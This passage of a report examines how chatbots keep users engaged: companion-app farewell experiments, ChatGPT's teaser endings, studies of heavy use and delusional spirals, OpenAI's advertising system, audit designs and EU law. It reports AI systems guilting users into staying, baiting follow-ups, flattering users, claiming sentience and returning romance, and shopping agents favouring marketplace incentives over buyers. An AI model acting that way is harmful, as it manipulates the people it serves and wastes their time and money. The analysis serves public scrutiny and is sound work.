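| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
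| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People were randomly assigned to see different replies, so the replies must have caused the extra time. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times as much engagement refers to the number of messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a plain farewell wrote almost nothing more.

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who heard about "one more thing" were clearly more curious than those who got a plain farewell, but no more likely to think they would enjoy carrying on. Enjoyment therefore does not explain why they stayed. The effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on knowing the chatbot for long. The more forceful replies made people angry, and angrier people did not stay longer but wrote more, apparently to tell the chatbot off.

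The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. Some were polite even after the companion's message described grabbing their arm, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. This is better evidence that people treat chatbots socially than a questionnaire would be, because these people used their own time to be polite.

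The harm to the company depended on the tactic. When the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, people's intention to speak badly of the app rose from 35 to 67 points, and many thought its maker deserved to be sued. Promising one more thing kept people six times as long as a plain farewell, but it did not significantly increase any of the harms to the company that the researchers measured. People did rate it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, so they noticed something but didn't mind enough to leave. This weakens the argument that users will punish a company that exploits them, because they punished only the clumsy tactics.

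The experiments covered only the next few minutes, and nobody checked whether participants would have come back the next day. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have very long sessions but also a high rate of users leaving for good. A trick that keeps someone in the app for another 80 seconds may not improve retention, and may even harm it. Participants also said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may have had more time to spare than someone who needed to leave.

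### The "if you want" endings

ChatGPT is not a companion app, but in March 2026 many users thought it was using the same tactic. For some time its answers had tended to end with an offer of more help. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes how a setting that seemed designed to stop these offers failed, but an explicit instruction never to end a response with a question worked.

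On March 3, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant with sample answers meant to show its smoother conversation. Several ended with an offer beginning "If you want". After answering a question about baseball contracts, the new model offered to explain why the off-season had felt quieter than expected, and called this "an interesting signal" about the sport's next phase. The older model's answer ended in much the same way. OpenAI evidently considered such endings acceptable, since it chose these answers to advertise the product.

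Users soon complained. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, Graham Barlow, the site's senior editor for AI, described asking what a heart valve replacement involves. ChatGPT explained it well, then offered to cover the risks, the survival rates and the famous people who had had the surgery, adding that there were "quite a few". Barlow had been ready to get on with the day but instead lost half an hour reading about celebrities. The phone app had a switch for follow-up suggestions but the website did not, so Barlow wrote a custom instruction, which reduced the suggestions without stopping them.

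On March 16, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes*. TechRadar reported on its *ChatGPT* news page that the update followed a backlash from users. OpenAI did not explain where the phrasing had come from or how it had reduced it.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the teasers probably come from the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. Some people had suspected instead that the model learned during training that teasers keep users talking. Developers can use the same models without OpenAI's prompt, so the researcher asked several GPT-5 models with no system prompt how to rake a yard, a question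 that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of 450 answers contained a teaser. Nor did any of 864 answers to a range of other questions from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Finding no cases in 450 tries makes a true rate above about 0.7% unlikely, so the difference from the website was large. The timing is also consistent with a system prompt change. The teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once, and the researcher could still produce them on March 16 but not on March 17. A company can change a system prompt for all its models in an afternoon, but would have to retrain each model separately. OpenAI had already changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in January by updating its system prompt.

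The evidence isn't conclusive. The researcher inferred from Twitter posts when the teasers began, and called that part speculative. The post doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to restore the prompt that ChatGPT used that week and see whether the teasers came back. The ChatGPT website may also differ from the bare models in other ways.

The answer also depends on what counts as a teaser. An offer to explain the survival rates makes clear what users would get, so they can decide whether they want it. "There are quite a few" draws them in by leaving out the names, much like "one more thing". Without any system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do related work in 70.6% of its answers and GPT-5.3 in 19%, compared with 6–7% for two Google models, so the tendency to end with an offer does seem to come from training. But a prompt asking for livelier conversation, for instance, could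 have turned ordinary offers into teasers, and the researcher accepts that something learned in training may have made this easy.

If a prompt was to blame, ChatGPT could have ended up baiting people without OpenAI training it on engagement. Someone only had to write an instruction without checking how it changed the last line of each answer. That mistake would be more forgivable and easier to correct, though Barlow still lost the same half hour. OpenAI hasn't said whether people sent fewer messages or came back less often after the teasers stopped. Those two figures would show whether the teasers had been serving users or only prolonging their visits.

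### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The farewell experiments lasted minutes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

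The chatbot's design affected how long people used it. Those who typed spent 4.4 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.6 and those with the expressive voice 6.2. Two-thirds of the gap between typing and the expressive voice therefore came from speech itself, perhaps because listening takes longer than reading.

The result that attracted most attention was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning compulsive and harmful use. The link was strongest for emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps,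 but it can't account for changes during the study, such as a relationship ending in the second week.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The experiment assigned conversation topics, which helps test whether confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they were less emotionally dependent and had less problematic use. These advantages faded among people who talked for longer, and among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. These results don't fit the simple explanation that sharing secrets leads to attachment. However, the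 assigned topic also changed how long people talked, so adjusting for time spent can distort the comparison.

Few participants were close to dependence. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, which is little compared with the very long conversations in the most serious reports. A trial of this size could also easily miss rare harms. If prolonged use seriously harmed one person in a thousand, the researchers would expect about one case, but the same rate among the 400 million people who then used ChatGPT each week would mean 400,000 cases.

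A second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary users. The researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as loneliness or pet names, so that no one read the conversations themselves. They also surveyed 4,076 people. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Emotional signs were more common in the power users' conversations, but most people in the sample used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way. Even among the power users, only a minority thought of it as a friend.

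The survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones. The software analysed only English, and its analysis was sometimes wrong. But its results broadly matched people's own answers and the trial's finding that a small group of heavy users differs from everyone else.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after these findings, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. The doubts about cause and effect were reasonable but a weak reason to delay. A reminder to take a break would barely inconvenience users if heavy use turned out to be harmless,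 and OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of heavy users to find out whether it helped.

### Conversations that turn romantic

The most detailed evidence about extreme use comes from people who say a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 such users, many of them through a support group. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and used a language model to label every message. They checked a sample of 560 labels by hand and agreed with the model 78% of the time.

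The researchers then tested whether certain messages predicted how much longer a conversation would run, accounting for how far along it already was. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to run longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Declarations of love tended to be mutual. Soon after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was, by the researchers' measure, 7.4 times more likely to do the same and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient.

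We can't tell whether the chatbot's affection kept people talking, because it wasn't assigned at random, unlike the farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' study. Someone planning a long evening of role-play is also more likely to bring up love, and a person who is already attached will both talk longer and express that attachment. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such messages could either promote heavy use or result from it, although they also write that the chatbots' "tactics" may be leading to excessive use.

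The sample is also a problem, because all 19 people reported harm and the researchers left out histories that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore can't show how often romantic talk ends badly, or whether it prolongs conversations among people who come to no harm. The paper also gives the number of participants who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another. It does show that in the worst cases the chatbot often returned users' affection and rarely discouraged the belief that someone was there. Even without proof that declarations of love prolong conversations, a company could reasonably stop its general-purpose chatbot from making them.

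### Telling value from dependence

Most people probably return for more ordinary reasons. Phang and colleagues found that people mainly used the chatbot for practical purposes, even in a sample drawn from voice mode, where signs of emotion are more common than in typed chats. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship. People who come back for help with a spreadsheet or a leaking tap presumably do so because the last answer was useful.

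This evidence is indirect, however, because it shows what people talk about, not why they return or whether they are glad they did. Barlow's half hour with the celebrities, for example, would count as a search for information. A small share of conversations can also involve many people. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship.

Questionnaires about dependence can make usefulness look like a problem. The scale in the OpenAI and MIT trial measures distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. A blind person who relies on ChatGPT to read labels and letters might well report both, even though the chatbot increases their autonomy. The important question is whether the person needs the chatbot to do something they want to do or has come to need the conversation itself.

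Ratings and return visits can't distinguish between these cases. Neither can long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily, because a dependent user may be sincerely satisfied. Several other measurements would distinguish between them better.

| Measurement | Expected if people return for value | Expected if they return from habit or pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove teasers or unprompted messages for a random group | Fewer finished tasks, and complaints that something is missing | Fewer messages, but as many finished tasks |
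| Pay a random group to stop for two weeks | Tasks take longer, and use recovers afterwards | Tasks go on much as before, and use stays lower afterwards |
| Offer users a limit on their own future use | Few people set one | Many people set one below their current use |
| Let users take their memory to a rival | Most stay, because they prefer the product | Not a test of habit, but many leave if only the effort of starting again held them |

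No single row would be conclusive. A person might set a limit because they think they ought to, and someone who is deeply attached might return from a two-week break more eager than before. People's reports of how they felt during the break, and when they missed the chatbot, would help to identify such cases. The dinner planner who misses it on Sunday, with a week of meals to arrange, misses its practical help. If they miss it at eleven at night with nothing to ask, usefulness is probably not the reason.

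A company could run the first of these tests at almost no cost, because it already tries out new features on random groups of users and would only have to withhold one from a random group. Researchers could run the second without any company's permission by recruiting users and paying them to stay away from the chatbot, as the economists did with social media.

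## Whether advertising can be kept apart from advice

Since February 2026, an American with a free account who asks ChatGPT to plan a week of dinners may find a labelled ad for a meal kit under the menu. OpenAI promises that advertisers don't influence the menu itself, a policy it calls answer independence. The promise matters because people can skip an ad, but they can't guard against bias in advice they have no reason to doubt. OpenAI runs its ads on separate software, which is good evidence that advertisers don't change an answer while ChatGPT is writing it. It is harder to tell whether advertising will gradually change how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

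### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published five principles for advertising on January 16, 2026, about three weeks before the first ads appeared:

- Advertising must support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI always labels them and keeps them separate.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
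- Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data behind their ads, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI also said that during the test it would not show ads to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

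Anyone can check whether ads are labelled and whether a paid plan is free of them, but only OpenAI can see what it optimises for and whether it has ever put revenue ahead of trust. Whether advertising influences the chatbot's answers is also hard to check, because users can't see what answer they would have got from a company with no advertisers.

On a narrow reading, the promise rules out only a particular ad changing a particular answer. OpenAI seems to have meant more, since it also wrote that ChatGPT's responses are driven by usefulness, "never by advertising". On this broader reading, OpenAI would break its promise if it trained ChatGPT to bring up products more often because such conversations earn more, even if no ad ever changed an answer.

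Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) found the first ads harmless enough and compared them with Google's from about 25 years earlier and Facebook's from 2012. Both companies began with modest formats and built far more elaborate advertising businesses. Battelle also noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads, and OpenAI has since added all three.

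### How ChatGPT picks an ad

OpenAI described its system on October 21, 2026, in a post on its *Engineering* page called *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), choosing an ad involves these steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. For the dinner planner, a query might be "vegetarian meal kit".
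2. An index finds ads whose numbers are close to those of the conversation. It works quickly because it settles for approximate matches.
3. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Others apply advertisers' targeting and OpenAI's policies, manage budgets and remove duplicates.
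5. An auction decides the placement and the price.
6. A last check drops ads that seem inappropriate or arrive too late.
7. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the language model as an "orchestrator" that also runs the auctions. The two accounts are compatible if the model starts the auction and a separate tool works out who wins.

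ChatGPT's ads run on separate services, models and code from its answers, so it can reply on time even when the ad system is slow or broken. This separation is stronger evidence than a label that the answers are independent of the ads, because a reply that doesn't wait for the ad auction can't depend on which advertiser won it.

But the separation works in only one direction. The ad system reads the conversation, so what ChatGPT writes can affect which ads qualify and how much they earn. When someone can't sleep, asking how old their mattress is may lead several companies to bid, while suggesting a walk may leave nothing to sell.

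Price also affects which ad appears. In February OpenAI said that when several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant ad first. In an auction, a less relevant ad can win with a higher bid. The table assumes that ChatGPT's auction ranks ads as search engines usually do, by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance of a click. The advertisers and their bids are invented.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Expected revenue each time the ad appears |
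|---|---|---|---|
| Meal kit | $3.00 | 1% | 3.0 cents |
| Grocery delivery | $1.50 | 3% | 4.5 cents |
| Cookbook | $0.80 | 4% | 3.2 cents |

Grocery delivery wins, although users would be more likely to click on the cookbook. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that one of OpenAI's tests uses a second-price auction, in which the winner pays only about what it needs to beat the runner-up. Here, that would be about $1.07 a click, since 3% of $1.07 is 3.2 cents.

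If advertisers bid for sales instead of clicks, the system also has to predict who will buy. If a delivery company bids $20 for each new customer and has a 0.3% chance of gaining one each time its ad appears, each showing is worth 6 cents to OpenAI on average, and the ad beats all three.

### Whether ads draw on past chats

OpenAI has given different accounts of whether ChatGPT's ads use a person's history or only the current conversation. In January, it said it planned to base its first ads on the current conversation. When the test began on February 9, it said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. On August 31, it wrote that the system uses the current conversation and may also use the person's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on their country and settings.

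By launch, OpenAI had widened the plan described in its January statement. In the United States, past chats have been able to shape ads since the first day, but users can turn off personalised ads with one setting or use another to stop ads from drawing on past chats and memory. In other countries, whether past chats can shape ads also depends on where the user lives, and OpenAI's August post doesn't list the countries that allow it.

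Suppose the dinner planner mentioned being vegetarian in a chat last spring. If the setting that lets ads use past chats is on, that remark could lead to an ad for a meat-free meal kit tonight. If the user turns that setting off but leaves personalisation on, ads can still be based on tonight's conversation and on which ads the user has clicked or hidden. The separate setting lets people who know about it use their history to get better menus without also having it used to personalise ads.

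OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad, but advertisers can still learn something about a person who clicks. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can add a fixed tag to the web address an ad links to, which identifies the ad that brought each visitor. If OpenAI had shown a lender's ad only beside conversations about unpaid bills, the lender could guess why a visitor had come. OpenAI says it has guardrails against very narrow targeting, which should limit such guesses. But if visitors give their names on the lender's website, the lender can still connect those names to the ad.

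### What has changed since the launch

Now that advertisers can pay for clicks or bid for sales, OpenAI needs to know what people do after they see an ad. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes two tools for this. A pixel, which is a piece of code on the advertiser's website, reports events such as purchases, and the Conversions API lets the advertiser's own computers send the same information. OpenAI said these signals would also help it show more relevant ads.

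These tools keep advertisers from seeing the conversation, but they also let OpenAI see whether a sale followed. Over time, the company can learn what sort of conversation tends to come before a sale. An ad system needs that knowledge to bid sensibly, and a company that wanted to steer its users would need it too. The privacy principle doesn't limit what OpenAI learns from advertisers, because it only restricts what the company gives them.

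Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wants people to judge the company's ads by whether they help users get things done, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now*. Sales are a poor measure of this, because a mattress sold to someone who didn't need it counts as much as one that relieves the buyer's back pain.

#### Ads during the wait

In October OpenAI began testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is working, in the processing time between prompts (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows pictures of groceries on the screen while the chatbot generates an image. OpenAI labels these ads and keeps them out of the generated image.

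People waiting for a picture have little else to look at, so these ads probably get more attention than a link under a finished answer. They also let OpenAI earn money from the wait, and a faster image generator would leave less time to show them. OpenAI still has good reasons to be quick, since slow products drive people away, but this revenue makes its promise about time spent harder to keep.

OpenAI is also making room for more ads. In the test MarTech describes, several advertisers can share one placement. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports agreements with two companies whose software helps advertisers buy space across the internet. OpenAI's own system still controls which ads appear.

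#### Ads that OpenAI helps to write

MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported on October 21 that OpenAI can now change an ad's headline, resize its images, translate its text and alter the page it links to, to make the ad more relevant. MediaPost expected this to unnerve some advertisers, who would lose control over their message.

OpenAI could keep a user's conversation private from an advertiser and still use it on the advertiser's behalf. Suppose a noodle restaurant submits the headline "Delivered in 20 minutes", and software changes it to "A treat after a long shift" for someone who has just complained about work. The restaurant never learns about the shift, but the user still reads an ad that exploits what they told their chatbot. Nothing in MediaPost's report suggests that OpenAI's tool has written anything like this.

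#### Sponsored Agents

In January OpenAI suggested that people who see an ad might soon be able to ask questions about it directly. In its mock-up, a traveller to Santa Fe saw a sponsored listing and could then chat about some desert cottages. On September 16, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking an ad.

The advertiser's agent can have more information about the cottages than an independent adviser, so it can tell a traveller at once whether they take dogs. But its replies are not part of ChatGPT's own answers, so the promise of independence doesn't cover them. If the traveller asks whether June is too hot for Santa Fe, ChatGPT should answer honestly, while the advertiser benefits if its agent recommends an early start and a cottage with a pool.

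The Next Web (2026) warned that conversational ads could "blur the line between commercial and organic content" more effectively than anything from Google or Meta, because they imitate the interface people came to use. A label at the start may not protect people much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, telling people that a reply came from AI didn't make it any less influential. "Sponsored" is a more useful warning than "AI", since people can infer from it which way the reply is biased. But they would still have to remember the label ten messages later, in a window that looks much like the one they had just left.

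#### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI has kept its rule against ads near sensitive topics. In October, Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the company's safeguards assess each conversation and help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks in *OpenAI's New Business Model* how software could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. If people had ten million sensitive conversations a day and the safeguards caught 99% of them, 100,000 could still carry ads.

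The rule also concerns where ads appear rather than what they sell. In October, OpenAI cited WeightWatchers as one of its successes. The company paid 15.3% less per new customer than its average in paid search, according to one measurement company. A request for light dinners isn't obviously a conversation about health. A diet ad wouldn't harm most people who make that request, but it might harm someone recovering from an eating disorder who asks in the same words.

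### How Google and Meta separate them

Google has shown ads with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, since 2024. It marks the ads as sponsored and matches them to both the search and the summary, so the answer affects which ads can run, as it does in ChatGPT. People at least expect ads in a search engine, and they can scroll down to the ordinary results to check the summary.

In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first, and said it would not use topics such as health, religion or politics for ads. Someone who chats about hiking may later see an ad for boots in another app. The advice looks free of advertising and the ad has its usual label, but the user may never connect the two. OpenAI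 places ads under the answer, which is more intrusive but easier to understand.

### What happens when ads enter the answer

*GenAI Advertising* (2024), by Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues, tested the design that OpenAI rules out, using a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants had trouble noticing the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ads higher. After learning about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

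The experiment shows why separating ads from answers matters, and that users' ratings are a bad way to monitor the separation. A company that tested both designs and looked only at ratings would have chosen the one that people objected to once they understood it. OpenAI's measures of trust have the same weakness. The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's separation has failed, because ChatGPT puts its ads below the answer.

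A company could also name no products in its answers and still favour its advertisers. Qiu and Mei's framework, published in May 2026, covers commercial influence beyond product mentions. An answer about insomnia, for example, might name no brand but list the mattress before stress, caffeine and late-night screens. An answer about a family holiday might compare hotels by their pools and leave out the option of staying with relatives. Every sentence in these answers could be true. The influence would lie in which considerations they included and in what order, so a search for brand names would miss it.

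The danger is greater when an assistant buys things itself. In CAVEAT, a September 2026 study of shopping agents, marketplace incentives cut the share of purchases that were the best available from 78.6% to 17.3%. If agents can respond this strongly to a marketplace's incentives, a company could keep all advertising out of its chatbot's answers and still have an agent that spends its users' money badly. The dinner planner therefore faces different risks when asking for a recipe and when telling an agent to order the ingredients, and OpenAI's principles were written for requests of the first kind.

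Chatbots have sold things badly so far, which is somewhat reassuring. Research published in November 2026 found ChatGPT to be a poor seller. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that the ads attracted clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after the click. Irrelevant ads also suggest that the chatbot is not yet shaping its conversations to suit advertisers.

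By October OpenAI had better results to show, though it chose the examples, and some came from companies whose business is measuring advertising. The WeightWatchers figure counts customers whom the measurement company credited to ChatGPT's ads, some of whom might have joined anyway. ChatGPT could still get better at selling, and OpenAI now collects the data it would need to improve it. An adviser can also steer people without much skill at persuasion, for example by listing the more expensive shoes first.

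### Why separate code leaves the question open

Engineers can keep two programs apart and still tune both to the same goal. OpenAI runs the ads, decides which version of ChatGPT to release, and trains the model that gives the advice. Advertising could affect the advice through decisions about any of these, even if the two systems share no code.

The simplest way for advertising to affect ChatGPT's advice is by influencing which version OpenAI releases. Suppose OpenAI has two versions that users like equally. In the first, 20% of conversations are suitable for an ad. In the second, 22% are, because it asks about products slightly more often. If each suitable conversation earns the same, the second version brings in 10% more ad revenue. ChatGPT's ads reached a rate of $3 billion a year in late November, so the difference would be worth $300 million a year. A manager who saw the revenue of both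 versions would be tempted to release the second, and might honestly describe it as better at helping people shop.

The managers could refuse to look at revenue, judge versions by retention instead, and still get a similar result if the version that talks more about products also brings people back more often. That would be less troubling, because people may return for help that they value. But OpenAI would still struggle to prove that the money hadn't influenced it.

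Ads could also influence answers less visibly, through training on user signals. A user who clicks thumbs-up may like the answer, the ad below it, or both. Suppose useful ads slightly improve people's opinion of the answers above them, so that an answer mentioning a product beats one that doesn't in 51% of comparisons. By the formula for preference training given earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the share of answers mentioning a product would rise from 10% to about 14%. This would happen without anyone at OpenAI asking for it, and with the ad system working as described. OpenAI could prevent it by excluding conversations with ads from its training data, or by using ratings only from accounts without ads.

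Advertising also gives OpenAI an extra reason to favor product features that involve shopping. It could build a better shopping feature before a better tool for mending clothes, or have ChatGPT offer a product comparison at the end of an answer. These features can be useful, since people do want help with shopping, and an assistant that refused to discuss products to avoid seeming commercial would serve them badly. But nobody can tell from the finished product how much advertising influenced the decision to build it.

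OpenAI has strong reasons to keep advertisers from influencing its chatbot's answers. Ads supply a small part of its revenue, and evidence that advertisers had corrupted the answers could drive away subscribers and business customers who are worth far more. This is a convincing reason to think OpenAI won't deliberately sell recommendations. It is a weaker reason to rule out a shift of a few percentage points in advertisers' favor that nobody chose and few users could notice. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users also went against OpenAI's interests, and the company released it because the metrics looked good.

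### What an audit would have to compare

The NYU Stern Center points out that, without access to the training data or later adjustments to the model, users can't check whether OpenAI has tilted its answers towards certain products. Outsiders can study the ads more easily. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. To find out whether advertising has changed the answers, researchers would need to compare them with answers that advertising couldn't have affected.

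ChatGPT's own settings provide one such comparison. Because free users can turn ads off, auditors could put the same questions to free accounts with and without them. Judges who didn't know which was which could then mark whether each answer steered the user towards a purchase when a free remedy would have done. To detect a rise from 20% to 22% reliably, they would need roughly

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

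answers from each group, where p is the average share and d is the difference. With p at 0.21 and d at 0.02, that comes to about 6,600. A university could afford this, although the auditors would have to make sure that both groups were using the same model.

If this test found no difference, it would support OpenAI's claim about its software. It would not reveal any effect of training, because both groups would be using a model with the same training. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would have the same weakness, so several kinds of comparison are needed.

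| Comparison | What it could reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Free accounts with ads on and off | Ads change answers as ChatGPT writes them | Misses any bias that training gave to both |
| Older and newer models, asked the same questions | Answers have moved towards things people can buy | Can't show whether advertising was the cause |
| Models trained with and without feedback from chats that carried ads | Ads have affected what the model learned | Only OpenAI can run it |

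Outsiders can compare models over time only if they start early, because companies retire old models. Researchers who saved ChatGPT's answers to several thousand ordinary questions before February 2026 would now have a valuable baseline, while those who start today can measure only further changes. They would also need to include questions with no obvious commercial side, such as how to sleep better or spend a free Saturday, because a new tendency to mention products would be most telling there.

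OpenAI is exploring tests with partners that compare different geographic areas, to show advertisers that its ads cause sales. It could use the same approach to show users that ads don't change its advice. It would train two small models that differ only in whether they learn from conversations with ads, and let an outside group compare their answers.

Even that would leave out decisions by managers. To check those, an auditor would need to read the documents behind each release and see which measures the managers were shown. If ad revenue was among them, a promise that ads don't influence answers would depend on the managers having ignored it. OpenAI could make the promise easier to believe by keeping revenue figures away from anyone who approves a new model, as Lange's proposal to separate the teams would require.

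## What laws and outside tests can enforce

An auditor can read the documents behind a release only if the company agrees or a law compels it. Several laws already restrict what chatbot companies may do to their users, and the European Union (EU) has proposed two more since September 2026. They differ mainly in what an enforcer has to prove. Researchers have also built tests that don't require anyone's permission, but these measure what a chatbot writes, not how it affects users.

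### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. To enforce the ban on manipulative techniques, a regulator has to show that:

- the system used such a technique
- it appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision
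- they made a decision they would not otherwise have made
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

If a chatbot suggests a $24 noodle order with the words "you've earned it", a regulator with enough data on orders might establish the first three points, but one takeaway is not significant harm. The act's preamble includes harms that build up over time, at least where a system exploits vulnerable people. Three such orders a week, each replacing a $4 recipe, would cost the user about $3,100 extra a year. The regulator would still have to show that the phrase, and not just hunger, caused the orders.

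The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective, and according to the preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. The ban can therefore apply to influence that nobody designed, though a company could still argue that its technique was not "purposefully" manipulative. The preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so Article 5 does not ban a chatbot from remembering a vegetarian's diet or suggesting the usual noodles.

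### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would require less proof. The Commission proposed it on November 11 to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), companies would have 12 months to comply once it entered into force, so if negotiations took a year, the rules would apply from late 2028.

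Article 10 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would forbid companies to design or operate online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Enforcers would not have to show significant harm. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A company could therefore break the rules by prolonging a conversation, even if the user buys nothing.

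ChatGPT's large "Keep chatting" button is clearly part of an interface, but a court might have to decide whether a sentence that a chatbot writes, such as a companion's promise of "one more thing", is too. Ten blacklisted practices would be illegal in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that they include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. That ban might cover a companion app that keeps pleading after the user has said goodbye.

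*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 would let users switch off features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on media accounts of a draft, lists among these features AI that simulates a relationship to keep people talking, and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. If the final text keeps that wording, a companion would need an off switch, but an always-on agent could still send unprompted messages about the user's own calendar.

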